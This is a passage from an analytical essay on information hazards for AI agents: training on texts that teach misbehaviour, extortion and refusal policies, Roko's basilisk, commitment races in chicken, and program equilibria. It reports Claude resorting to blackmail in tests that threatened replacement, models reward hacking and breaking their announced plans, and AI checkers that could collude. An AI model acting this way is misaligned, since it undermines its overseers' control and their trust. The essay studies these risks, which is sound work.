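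These models were small, the researchers trained only one of each, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what an agent would do in a long task. Anthropic researchers have nevertheless reached a similar conclusion about a larger model, Claude, which had resorted to blackmail in tests that threatened it with replacement. The Next Web (2026) quoted them as saying that they believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment by Tice and colleagues makes their interpretation plausible but does not show that it is right about Claude.

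### Human characters as role models

A model can also learn bad behavior from fictional people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had already been post-trained, on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful character, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. It never did so when the user stayed polite.

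Models also picked up attitudes that no character stated. In another set of stories, the characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested they disliked the work. After these stories, Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

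The researchers gave helpful characters one odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters another. The model adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When the model had a standing instruction to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. Models therefore seem to copy the characters they resemble, and a well-behaved assistant may be most at risk from stories about admirable people with one bad habit.

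The experiment with insulted characters is also the clearest case of harm to the learner's own goals. GPT-4.1 was already a helpful assistant, whereas a model early in pretraining has no settled aims for a bad example to undermine. If GPT-4.1 aimed to help its users, including rude ones, the stories worked against that aim.

### Filtering, retraining and better examples

One reply is that engineers control what a model reads. They can filter out harmful text before training and retrain the model if some gets through. People have no comparable protection, since nobody can review everything an adult reads or reliably undo its effects.

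Filtering helps, as the fall from 45% to 31% shows, but it protects the model only if someone else has judged the text first. The model cannot screen the text itself during training, because processing a document changes the model's weights. Similarly, in one of Bostrom's examples, parents who keep their children away from delinquent peers have to know which peers are delinquent.

The reviewer also has to know what to look for. A blocklist aimed at discussion of AI would miss the stories about people in *Story Imprinting*. In the spreadsheet experiment, two language models screened the stories and removed any that explicitly stated the character's preference, but the remaining stories still conveyed it. A reviewer told to look for implied attitudes would probably have caught many of them. Checking a sample may not be enough either. Someone who read 50 of the 6,000 advice stories at random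 would have had a 43% chance of finding none in which a character gave harmful advice.

Retraining likewise requires someone to notice that the model has changed. A tester who was always polite, for example, would never have seen GPT-4.1 give harmful advice. Retraining also cannot simply delete a lesson from the weights. In the reward hacking experiments, helpfulness training suppressed the behavior, but the models trained on text about Claude cheating were still quicker to seek reward once cheating earned it.

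Adding good examples may work better than either method. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did, and combining the two helped little more. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Many of the added documents showed an AI system considering the harmful option and rejecting it, so the model learned about bad behavior without learning to predict that it would behave that way itself. Bostrom similarly argued that people can become wiser by knowing something about evil. But someone has to decide which examples are good, and anyone using the method could instill whatever values they preferred.

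AI systems have one advantage over human readers here. A finished model can read a document in its context, without changing its weights, and advise on whether to train a later model on it. Unlike a human censor, the model doesn't remember the document after the run ends. The review still depends on the model's judgment, which the document may distort while it is in the context. And there is no review if a system trains on its daily conversations before anyone has read them.

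## Threats that work only on someone who has heard them

A threat can harm a target even if she understands it perfectly and her goals never change. In Bostrom's blackmail example, the target is safe until she hears the threat, and then she must choose between paying and risking exposure.

A threat works only if the target can hear it, understand it, and believe that the threatener will carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described how people can therefore evade extortion by being hard to reach. He counted a person's hearing aid and the reliability of the mail as parts of rationality, because losing either can make the person harder to threaten. He also gave the example, quoted in the blog post *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, of a business that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency. The agency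 can make demands of the debtors, but the business is no longer available to hear their pleas or threats.

### A threat in numbers

Suppose a threatener demands 30 and threatens to do harm that would cost the target 100. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 5. If the target thinks a refusal will lead to the harm with probability p, refusing costs 100p on average and paying costs 30. The target therefore pays if

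100p > 30, or p > 0.3

At a p of 0.4, refusing costs 40, so the target pays. At 0.2, refusing costs only 20, so the target refuses.

This assumes that the threatener leaves a paying target alone. Schelling asked whether a threatener also needs to guarantee this. It might, because if the harm would still follow payment with probability 0.2, a target who pays loses 30 + 20 = 50 on average. A target with a p of 0.4 would then do better to refuse.

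None of these calculations includes fear. A frightened person might overestimate p and comply when a calmer one would refuse, but a perfectly calm agent with a p of 0.4 complies too. The agent needs only a belief about what the threatener will do and something to lose. As *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) puts it, threats are effective only when they involve something an agent values. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, define coercion between AI agents in terms of threatened and imposed costs. They note that AI agents may not experience harm but do have tasks to complete, tools they depend on and performance scores, all of which others can threaten.

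Training affects which threats can influence a model. A model trained to identify with its weights objects more strongly to their deletion, so a threat to delete them would probably influence it more. But a model trained to be indifferent to its own fate would not be immune to threats. If it cares about its user, someone can threaten the user's money or files instead.

Good's theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to what the knower learns, so it doesn't rule out this harm, even though the threat is free, accurate and relevant information. The threatener decides to make the threat because the target will hear it, and the harm arises from that decision. Once the threatener is ready to act, the target gains from knowing, since it can pay 30 instead of losing 40 on average.

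p can be above zero even though a threatener gains nothing directly by spending 5 to punish a refusal. A target who was sure that the threatener cared only about this one encounter would refuse. But the threatener might want to frighten future victims, might have bound itself to act, or might act out of spite or by mistake.

### Being out of reach

Ignorance protects the target only if the threatener knows that the message did not arrive. Suppose the threat lands in a spam folder and the threatener takes the silence for a refusal. If p is 0.4, the target loses 40 on average and would have done better to read the message and pay. If the threatener knows that the target can't receive messages, they have no reason to make the threat, and the target loses nothing.

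Let k be the probability that the threatener knows the target is out of reach. The target then loses 40(1 − k) on average. If k is above 0.25, this is less than the 30 it would pay if it heard the threat. Against a threatener who always carries out its threats, the average loss is 100(1 − k), so k has to be above 0.7. A more determined threatener therefore makes hidden ignorance more dangerous. Schelling described the geographical way of evading extortion as "conspicuously isolating himself". The isolation has to be conspicuous because a threatener who doesn't know about it may still carry out the threat.

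AI agents that handle messages would have difficulty avoiding threats. A customer service agent has to read what customers send, so a threat is already in its context by the time the agent can recognize it. An operator can reset the context, but the threatener may still know that the message arrived and can send it again to the next run. An operator could also announce that a filter removes threats before the agent sees them. That would help only if threateners believed it and the operator did not read the removed messages and give in on the agent's behalf.

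Some of Schelling's other defenses leave the target informed but unable to comply. A person could have their assets legally impounded or break the hand they use to sign checks. An operator can achieve the same result for an AI agent without harming it, by giving it no authority to make payments.

The law can also make compliance more expensive. Schelling gives the example of England, where it was once a serious crime to pay off pirates on the coast. In the example above, a penalty of 70 for paying would raise the cost of compliance to 100, so the target would have no reason to pay even if the harm were certain to follow a refusal. Such a law protects people pirates would otherwise threaten, but it is hard on anyone they threaten anyway.

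Under a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so a threatener cannot check their votes or make a punishment depend on them. But if an AI agent's logs are open to outsiders, a threatener could use them to confirm that the agent had complied.

### Being known to refuse

A target who cannot avoid hearing threats can try to become known for refusing them. A threatener who believes the target will refuse expects no payment and has no reason to threaten. The calculation is the same as for ignorance, except that k is now the probability that the threatener believes the target will refuse. With a p of 0.4, a policy of refusing is better than paying if k is above 0.25. Against someone who always carries out threats, k has to be above 0.7. Unlike someone who never heard the threat, a target who refuses can also call the police or move their valuables.

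Refusing is harder if a threat arrives anyway. With a p of 0.4, refusing now costs 40 and paying costs 30, so an agent that reconsiders will pay. A threatener who foresees this has good reason to make the threat. The agent must therefore be disposed to refuse even when paying looks cheaper. One way is to follow an updateless policy, a plan that the agent chooses as best before any evidence arrives and follows whatever it later learns. People may do something similar out of pride or anger. An AI agent could acquire the disposition in training, or its operator could write a rule against such payments into the software that controls its funds.

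The policy does not always have to be absolute. Suppose the threatener keeps any payment and always punishes refusal. If the target refuses with probability r, the threatener's average gain is

30(1 − r) − 5r

This is negative once r is above 6/7, or about 86%, so the target could give in occasionally and still not be worth threatening. But a bluffer who never carries out threats loses nothing when the target refuses. If sending the message is also free, any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile, so only always refusing removes the incentive.

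A target who refuses can lose a lot when the threatener does not believe the target's policy. Refusing someone who always carries out threats loses the target 100, which is 70 more than paying. Refusing could still be worthwhile if it deters others who see it from making at least three later demands of 30. The target gains nothing if nobody notices the refusal, or if the target would not have faced another threat anyway. A reputation for refusing has no effect on someone with an independent reason to do the harm. A government that imprisons tax evaders to deter other citizens will probably imprison a determined refuser too.

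An agent that refuses to give in to threats also has to distinguish them from offers. Schelling pointed out that even a commercial offer is backed by the threat of "no sale", so an agent that rejected every conditional demand could not trade. *Beneficent Intelligence* draws on the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer to explain the difference. In coercion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than they were to begin with, and has no independent right to do so. A supplier who wants an extra 30 for next month's delivery is making an offer if it has promised nothing, but a threat if the buyer has already paid for the delivery.

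The two sides may disagree about the starting point, and so about whether a proposal is a threat. *Beneficent Intelligence* gives the example of firms that control access to essential services and can extract concessions over people's personal data by threatening to lock them out. The firm might describe this as its terms of service, while a user who has come to depend on the service would see a threat. An agent that strictly refuses to give in to threats could then start a costly conflict with someone who believes they have made an ordinary offer.

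### How language models respond to threats

AI agents may face threats from other AI agents as well as from people. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested how models acting as managers treated a subordinate model that refused a task. The managers' behavior differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither escalated to threats nor falsely reported success.

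Smith and colleagues examined whether threats benefit whoever makes them. In one of their experiments, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent instructed to coerce the other got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when instructed to negotiate fairly. However, 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended without a meeting.

An agent scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly time or no meeting. On this scale, the average score in the coercive negotiations was about 0.54. An agent that settled for an acceptable time in every run would have averaged 0.5, so the threats gained little overall. Coercion raised the score in 9 of the 18 model pairings and lowered it in 7.

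Most of the failed talks involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise, while the other agent tended to hold out for its first choice. Failing to schedule a meeting was worse for both agents than compromising. These failures resemble the harmful case in the threat game, in which the target does not give in and the threatener has not foreseen it.

The experiment is only limited evidence about threats, though. Agents told to persuade also failed to reach a deal in 34.9% of runs, so many of the breakdowns may have come more from stubborn bargaining than from a refusal to yield to threats. The coercive negotiations were also limited to 8 turns instead of 12, which probably prevented some late agreements. Two of the six models in the coercive role rarely made threats: Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 17 of its roughly 300 scheduling runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. The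 results therefore show the effect of telling an agent to use threats, which is not quite the same as the effect of a threat.

A model may resist pressure without having a sensible policy for when to refuse. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide points and the other accepts or refuses. In the usual version, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so the second player never gains by refusing. In another version, the second player gets a guaranteed amount for refusing, and so should refuse any smaller offer.

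Only one of the twelve models set its threshold for refusing offers at the guaranteed amount. Three had no threshold, and one of these accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. Two models rejected nearly every offer in the usual version. Another had no threshold until the payoffs changed, and then used the typical human threshold instead of the one that fit the new payoffs, which suggests that it had memorized how people play.

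In the threat game, a model like the two that rejected nearly everything might refuse just as readily if the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, or if the demand were a fair offer. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has weighed the consequences or adopted a policy. The ultimatum game is also much simpler than most real negotiations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that results from such games are hard to generalize, partly because the behavior of language model agents depends heavily on context.

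A prompt can specify which threats a model should take seriously. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies agents with an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what their users value. It includes a prompt that tells a model never to give in to ineffective threats and always to give in to highly effective ones. The examples of ineffective threats include a demand for $10 billion from someone with an average income, who could not pay it, and a protester's threat to stop watering their own houseplants, which would not hurt the manufacturer they want to influence. The model is to assume that the user is a human with typical values unless it has information about the user's values.

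A model that followed this prompt perfectly would not be fooled by bluffs, but it would still be worth threatening. Anyone who knew about the instruction would have a reason to make their threats more effective. Judging credibility well helps the target estimate how likely a threat is to be carried out, while a policy of refusal is meant to stop the threat from being made.

Less is known about whether models can tell threats from offers. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond on how language model agents reason about the two.

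A model with a sound policy still has to convince others that it will follow that policy, and an announcement may not be enough. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games over ten rounds. Before each move, the models planned in private and then publicly announced what they would do. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the model's private plan when it made them.

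Some models also treated announcements as binding while others treated them as nonbinding, and the resulting differences in payoff appeared in the opening round and lasted throughout the game. An AI agent that announced "I never pay" might therefore deter one model but not another. A record of past refusals would be better evidence that it won't pay, as would a restriction on its funds that outsiders could check. Even these might fail if the threatener believed that the agent's operator could intervene and pay.

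### Roko's basilisk

An extreme version of the problem is a threat that supposedly applies to people as soon as they think of it. In 2010, a user called Roko posted an example on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. He imagined a future superintelligent AI, otherwise benevolent, that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped to create it. It would do this to give people in the present a reason to help. People who never thought of the AI would be safe, since the prospect of punishment could not have influenced them. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with its stare.

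Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded LessWrong, considered the idea a potential information hazard and banned discussion of it there for five years. There were reports that some users panicked, but others later dismissed those reports as exaggerated.

The threat game gives several reasons to reject the argument. By the time the AI exists, punishing people cannot change whether they helped to create it. Like the threatener who spends 5 after a refusal, the AI would lose something and gain nothing, and a benevolent AI would presumably count the suffering as a further loss. A defender of the argument could reply that the AI might follow a policy of punishment because people in the past had predicted that it would. But nobody today can inspect an AI that does not exist or reliably predict what it will decide. If people's fears do not depend on what the AI will actually do, it gains nothing by carrying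 out the punishment they fear. It also gains nothing from threatening people who would not give in.

The argument also gives no reason to worry about this AI in particular. Another possible AI might punish everyone who helped create the first, and without evidence about which AI is more likely, the threats give a person no more reason to help than to refuse. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God to be safe, has the same problem, because a rival god might punish that belief.

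Someone could try to make the threat work by making the punishment worse. If the harm is 1 trillion instead of 100, the target in the threat game pays 30 whenever p is above 0.00000000003. Anyone who names a large enough number could then exploit an agent that simply maximizes expected utility, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. An AI system that did this calculation literally might be more vulnerable than a person who dismissed the story. Its developers could not rely on ignorance to protect it, since a model trained on large amounts of web text has probably already been trained on descriptions of the basilisk.

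## Learning a rival's commitment first: the game of chicken

A threatener sends a message because they want something from the target. A fact about a rival can do similar harm without any message or demand. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives one set of payoffs, with A's first:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
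| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A thinks B will go straight with probability p, A's expected payoff is −p for swerving and (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p for going straight, so going straight is better only if p is below 0.1. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which includes chicken among its tests of AI models, notes that the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, both drivers choose at random, each going straight 10% of the time with these payoffs.

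### Steering wheels and blindfolds

Suppose B throws the steering wheel out of the window and A sees it happen. A now knows that B will go straight, so A can get −1 by swerving or −10 by not swerving. A swerves, and B gets 1. A has reasoned correctly, and fear of the crash plays no part in the calculation.

If A were wearing a blindfold, B could not make A swerve by throwing out the wheel. B would have to guess what A would do, and a driver who can't see is unlikely to swerve in time. Since B should swerve if there is more than a 10% chance that A will go straight, B would probably swerve, and A would get 1 instead of −1.

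Like being out of reach of a threat, the blindfold helps A only if B knows about it. Otherwise, B may throw out the wheel, expecting A to see this and swerve, and they will crash. Once the wheel is gone, A gains 9 by seeing that it is, because swerving gets A −1 and crashing gets −10. A is at a disadvantage because B knows that A will see the commitment and respond to it. If both drivers put on blindfolds, each expecting the other to notice and swerve, both go straight and get −10.

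Erasing B's commitment from an AI driver's context doesn't help the AI. B still can't swerve, and the AI, no longer knowing this, may go straight and crash. A fresh copy that never saw the commitment has the same problem. To gain the advantage of the blindfold, the operator would have to withhold the information before B committed, and B would have to know it was being withheld.

### The race to commit

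In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who choose only by expected consequences have a reason to commit as early as possible. Such agents give in to commitments they learn about and exploit others who give in. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done.

Suppose there is a probability q that B has already committed, and A can either commit now or look first to see whether B has. If an uncommitted B will see A's commitment and swerve, committing without looking has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q. If looking takes no time, A can look, then swerve if B has committed and commit otherwise. This has an expected payoff of −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q, so looking is never worse, as Good's theorem implies.

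But if B would use the delay to commit, A gets −1 after looking, whatever it sees. Committing without looking is then better whenever q is below 2/11, or about 18%. If both drivers put q at 10%, both commit and crash. Given that the other committed, each would have done better to look and swerve.

In this race, "first" refers to the order in which agents learn of commitments, not the order in which they make them. Suppose A commits on Monday and B, who hasn't heard, commits on Tuesday. They crash, because A's earlier commitment did not influence B. Now suppose A can predict on Monday that B will commit on Tuesday whatever A does. A gives way, and B gets the advantage of moving first although its commitment comes later. Merely thinking about a rival can therefore be hazardous, because A can learn of B's commitment by predicting it, without observing anything.

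The pressure to commit early pushes agents to commit while they know little. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely but define bullying differently. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

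For example, suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets the same fraction of its maximum, two thirds. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, together they demand 117 units, and each sees the other as a bully. They could have noticed the problem by comparing rules before committing, but an agent in a race may not want to wait.

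Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent systems might make their commitments before they were wise enough to foresee such a disaster. He was not sure the problem was a big one, and he acknowledged that reputation often discourages bullying, though less so when the stakes are very high or the encounter won't be repeated.

Current models reason about commitments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a tournament of simulated nuclear crises, Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time, so a rival who trusted its earlier record would have been misled. These results show that models think about how their commitments look to others, but not that a model would commit early to avoid learning about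 a rival.

### Plans that new information cannot overturn

One proposed solution is an updateless policy, a plan fixed in advance that can keep an agent from giving in to threats. The usual example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts decisions accurately and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails.

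After tails, paying brings nothing in return. But before the toss, being someone who will pay is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An agent that reconsiders after seeing tails will refuse to pay. Omega predicts this, so the agent gets nothing after heads either, and its expected gain is zero. If it had been asked for a binding answer before the toss, it would have agreed to pay, so seeing the coin costs it $4,950 on average. Seeing the coin can cost the agent money even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If Omega is right with probability r, whether the agent would pay or refuse, a policy of paying is better when $10,000 × (2r − 1) is more than $100, which is true when r is above 50.5%.

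In Nesov's example, you have no chance to commit to paying beforehand, because you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. An updateless agent pays anyway, because that is what it would have chosen beforehand. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes this as a single general commitment, made in advance, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

An agent like this does not need to avoid information. Its policy can use what it learns, as in "take an umbrella if it is raining", or ignore it, as in "pay Omega even after tails". As in the proof of Good's theorem, it can always act as it would have without the information, and it does so whenever responding would be harmful. Judged by its original probabilities, looking can't leave it worse off in expectation unless someone penalizes it for looking.

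In chicken, A could adopt a policy of going straight even after seeing B throw out the steering wheel. As with a policy of refusing threats, its value depends on whether the other side knows about it. Suppose B foresees the policy and swerves with probability k, and otherwise commits to going straight. The policy is then worth k − 10(1 − k) = 11k − 10 to A, while always giving way is worth −1. Going straight is better only if k is above 9/11, or about 82%.

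A milder policy is less risky. Suppose A responds to a commitment by going straight only 10% of the time. A rival who commits then gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, which is less than the 0 that both would get by swerving, so the policy deters a rival who knows about it, and both can swerve. If the rival commits anyway, A loses 1.9 on average, instead of the 1 it would lose by always giving way. The milder policy beats always giving way if k is above about 47%.

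Following a plan can also require an agent to do something that looks terrible at the time. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, which you can see, and the right one will cover your living room in glitter. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right box. If it had predicted that you would take the left box, it would have kept that box empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

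Before the prediction, a plan to take the left box almost guarantees you will avoid hours of cleaning, at a minuscule risk of death. If you think that trade is worth making, you will follow the plan even when you can see the bomb, and burn to death. MacAskill considers this a decisive objection to the theory. The post replies that you would have wanted to make the commitment in advance, and that keeping it is a way of cooperating with your past self. This is a reason to make the commitment if you can, but someone who rejects the theory can still doubt that carrying it out is rational.

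### Choosing what to respond to

Even an agent that isn't afraid to learn must decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on. If A's policy is to swerve when B commits, B can exploit it by committing. If A's policy is to ignore B's commitment, A will crash when B commits anyway. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what A had learned, and B could influence it.

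Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) cites Soto on a version of this problem. Agents may respond only to coarse facts about a rival, such as its general kind of strategy, because they worry that the rival could exploit a response to finer details. Such an agent has no reason to avoid learning the details, but it gives up the benefit of acting on them.

The facts an agent should act on depend on its probabilities. A reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If No-mega appears with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Two updateless agents with different estimates of p could therefore adopt opposite policies without either making an error in reasoning.

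In chicken, such differences can lead to a crash. Suppose both drivers are updateless, and each is 90% confident that the other will foresee its policy and swerve. Going straight seems to be worth 11 × 0.9 − 10 = −0.1, which is better than −1, so both adopt it and crash. The harm came from choosing a policy based on beliefs that more information would have corrected, not from learning something.

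Updateless policies may also make the race worse. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) points out that agents known to be updateless have an advantage over those that reconsider, so agents are under pressure to become updateless as soon as possible. An early AI system might then adopt a version of updatelessness that can't handle possibilities it hadn't considered. It could assign a probability to every policy it knew about and still have no sensible response to a new one.

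*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before simulating its rival in detail, and that it should make its punishments proportionate. For instance, if two agents each demand 51% of a pie, they can destroy small amounts of each other's share and end up with 47% each, instead of going to war.

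Days later, the author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy: give way to any rival that committed without knowing about this exception. The exception avoids a crash and can't encourage these rivals to commit, because they didn't know about it. But if sensible agents add it, thoughtless agents that commit early will win. The author still thought proportionate punishment could keep a small disagreement from becoming a disaster.

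A similar disagreement appeared in 2026 in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the LessWrong version of DiGiovanni's agenda. A reader expected smart agents with the right decision theory to solve the problem, since nobody gains by threatening an agent known to have a suitable policy. DiGiovanni replied that a rival might already have committed, expecting the agent to have a different policy. The reader's solution works if the rival can predict the policy accurately before committing, but a rival racing to commit first has a reason not to wait.

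DiGiovanni proposes making crashes less harmful, without changing what the parties demand, through safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AI systems might agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

In chicken, suppose this reduced the loss from a crash from 10 to 3. A driver who took the smaller loss into account would go straight whenever p was below 1/3, instead of 1/10, and crashes could become more common. The agents therefore have to bargain as if the loss were still 10. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use such arrangements, but warns that hasty commitments could rule them out. It is also unclear when each agent would want to take part.

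### Programs that read each other

So far, A has done worse because B knew A would learn of B's commitment. But both sides can also benefit from learning about each other's commitments, and computer programs may be able to learn about them much better than people can. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes an example that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Two players submit programs to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

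Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two identical programs of this kind cooperate, so each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In a single round without readable code, both players would defect.

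Requiring identical code is fragile, because a different variable name is enough to prevent cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more robust program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If the maximum is large enough, two DupocBots both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A defector can't exploit DupocBot, because no valid proof of the defector's cooperation exists.

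Programs may not need full access to each other's code to cooperate. When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about each other, more transparency still made more cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players whose behavior depends continuously on both players' internal parameters. If that dependence is strong enough, learners that each pursue only their own payoff can move from defection toward cooperation. But cooperation between AI systems is not always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work could collude instead.

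The identical-code method can also work in chicken. If both players submit a program that swerves when the other program's code is identical to its own and goes straight otherwise, both swerve and get 0. A player who switches to another program gets at most −1. But punishing is more dangerous for the punisher than in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a defector raises the punisher's payoff from 0 to 1. In chicken, going straight against a program that always goes straight lowers the punisher's payoff from −1 to −10.

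Unequal outcomes also remain possible. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize is still an equilibrium when they submit programs. It is therefore an equilibrium for one player to submit "always go straight" and the other "always swerve". A program that simply reads its rival and makes the best response gives that rival a reason to submit "always go straight", just as a driver who can see gives a rival a reason to throw out the steering wheel. Players then race to commit to a program instead of an action.

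Language models can already read simple programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave them 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden. Newer models may do better. But if a driver's conclusion that a rival would swerve were wrong 12% of the time, the driver should still swerve, because going straight is the better choice in this version of chicken only when that error rate is below 10%.

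Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs over ten rounds, reading the opponent's previous program before writing each new one. The models instructed to deceive wrote programs with feints and attempts at exploitation, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. Readable code may have limited what deception could achieve, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

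A language model is harder to read than any of these programs, and a rival that inspected its weights would still need to know the instructions in its context. An operator could avoid this difficulty by giving the final decision to a short program that outsiders can check.

### Sharing a secret without being exploited

Greater transparency may also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. One country knows whether its own army is strong and which of two locations is its weak point. If it could prove that its army is strong, the other country might offer it a better deal and avoid a war. But inspectors who assess the army will also discover the weak point.

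Suppose the first country would gain 2 from a sneak attack on the correct location and lose 3 from an attack on the wrong one. Without the information, an attack has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the country doesn't attack. With the information, it would attack and gain 2. The second country foresees this and refuses the inspection, and if the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, the two may go to war. The first country is therefore worse off because the second expects it to use the information to attack.

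DiGiovanni and Clifton show how programs could solve this problem. Each program reveals its private information only if the other is committed to the agreed outcome, and otherwise withholds it and punishes the other side. In their model, the first country's program could receive both facts and still be unable to order the sneak attack. (A copy that inspected the army and returned only a decision would also limit what the country learned.) They prove that such programs can achieve any feasible outcome, including every efficient one, that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others punished it. In 2023 they wrote that current systems lacked the necessary abilities.

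### Why better commitment can speed up the race

Programs that can make binding, checkable commitments can use them to cooperate, but also to lock in demands. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and discover too late that the total is 120%. Faster verification would help, but only if each system waited for it before committing.

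Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect AI systems to have more trouble with this than people do. People can rarely make an unbreakable resolution at will. He recalled a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it. A program, however, can bind itself by altering its own code, and others may find that change easier to verify than a human promise. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, which would make it less risky for them to threaten others.

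These reasons apply to programs that can bind themselves. A language model's announcement that it will never yield is a much weaker commitment, because models often don't do what they announce and an operator can change their instructions. Current models are therefore less able than the programs in these theories to reach a program equilibrium or to lock themselves into a crash, unless someone builds the commitment into the software around them.

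Operators could reduce the danger by making every commitment provisional for a fixed period, so that both sides could compare demands before their commitments became binding. But DiGiovanni points out that an AI system may not want to be known for revoking its commitments, because a rival could respond by demanding more.

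## Secrets that make their holder a target

A driver in a game of chicken is at a disadvantage because a rival knows what the driver will learn. People can also become targets because of what they already know, even if they never meant to use it. Bostrom's main example is the two doctors who refused to sign the false death certificate for Stalin's wife and whom the state later executed. Their refusal complicates the example because it showed both that they knew the real cause of death and that they might not keep quiet.

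Someone who wants such a secret kept may attack the holder to silence them, and someone who wants to learn it may press the holder to reveal it. The first wants the knowledge to disappear and the second needs it intact, so a defense against one can help the other attacker. If the doctors had left a signed statement with a friend abroad, killing them would have achieved less, but a questioner would have had one more person to press.

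### Being worth silencing

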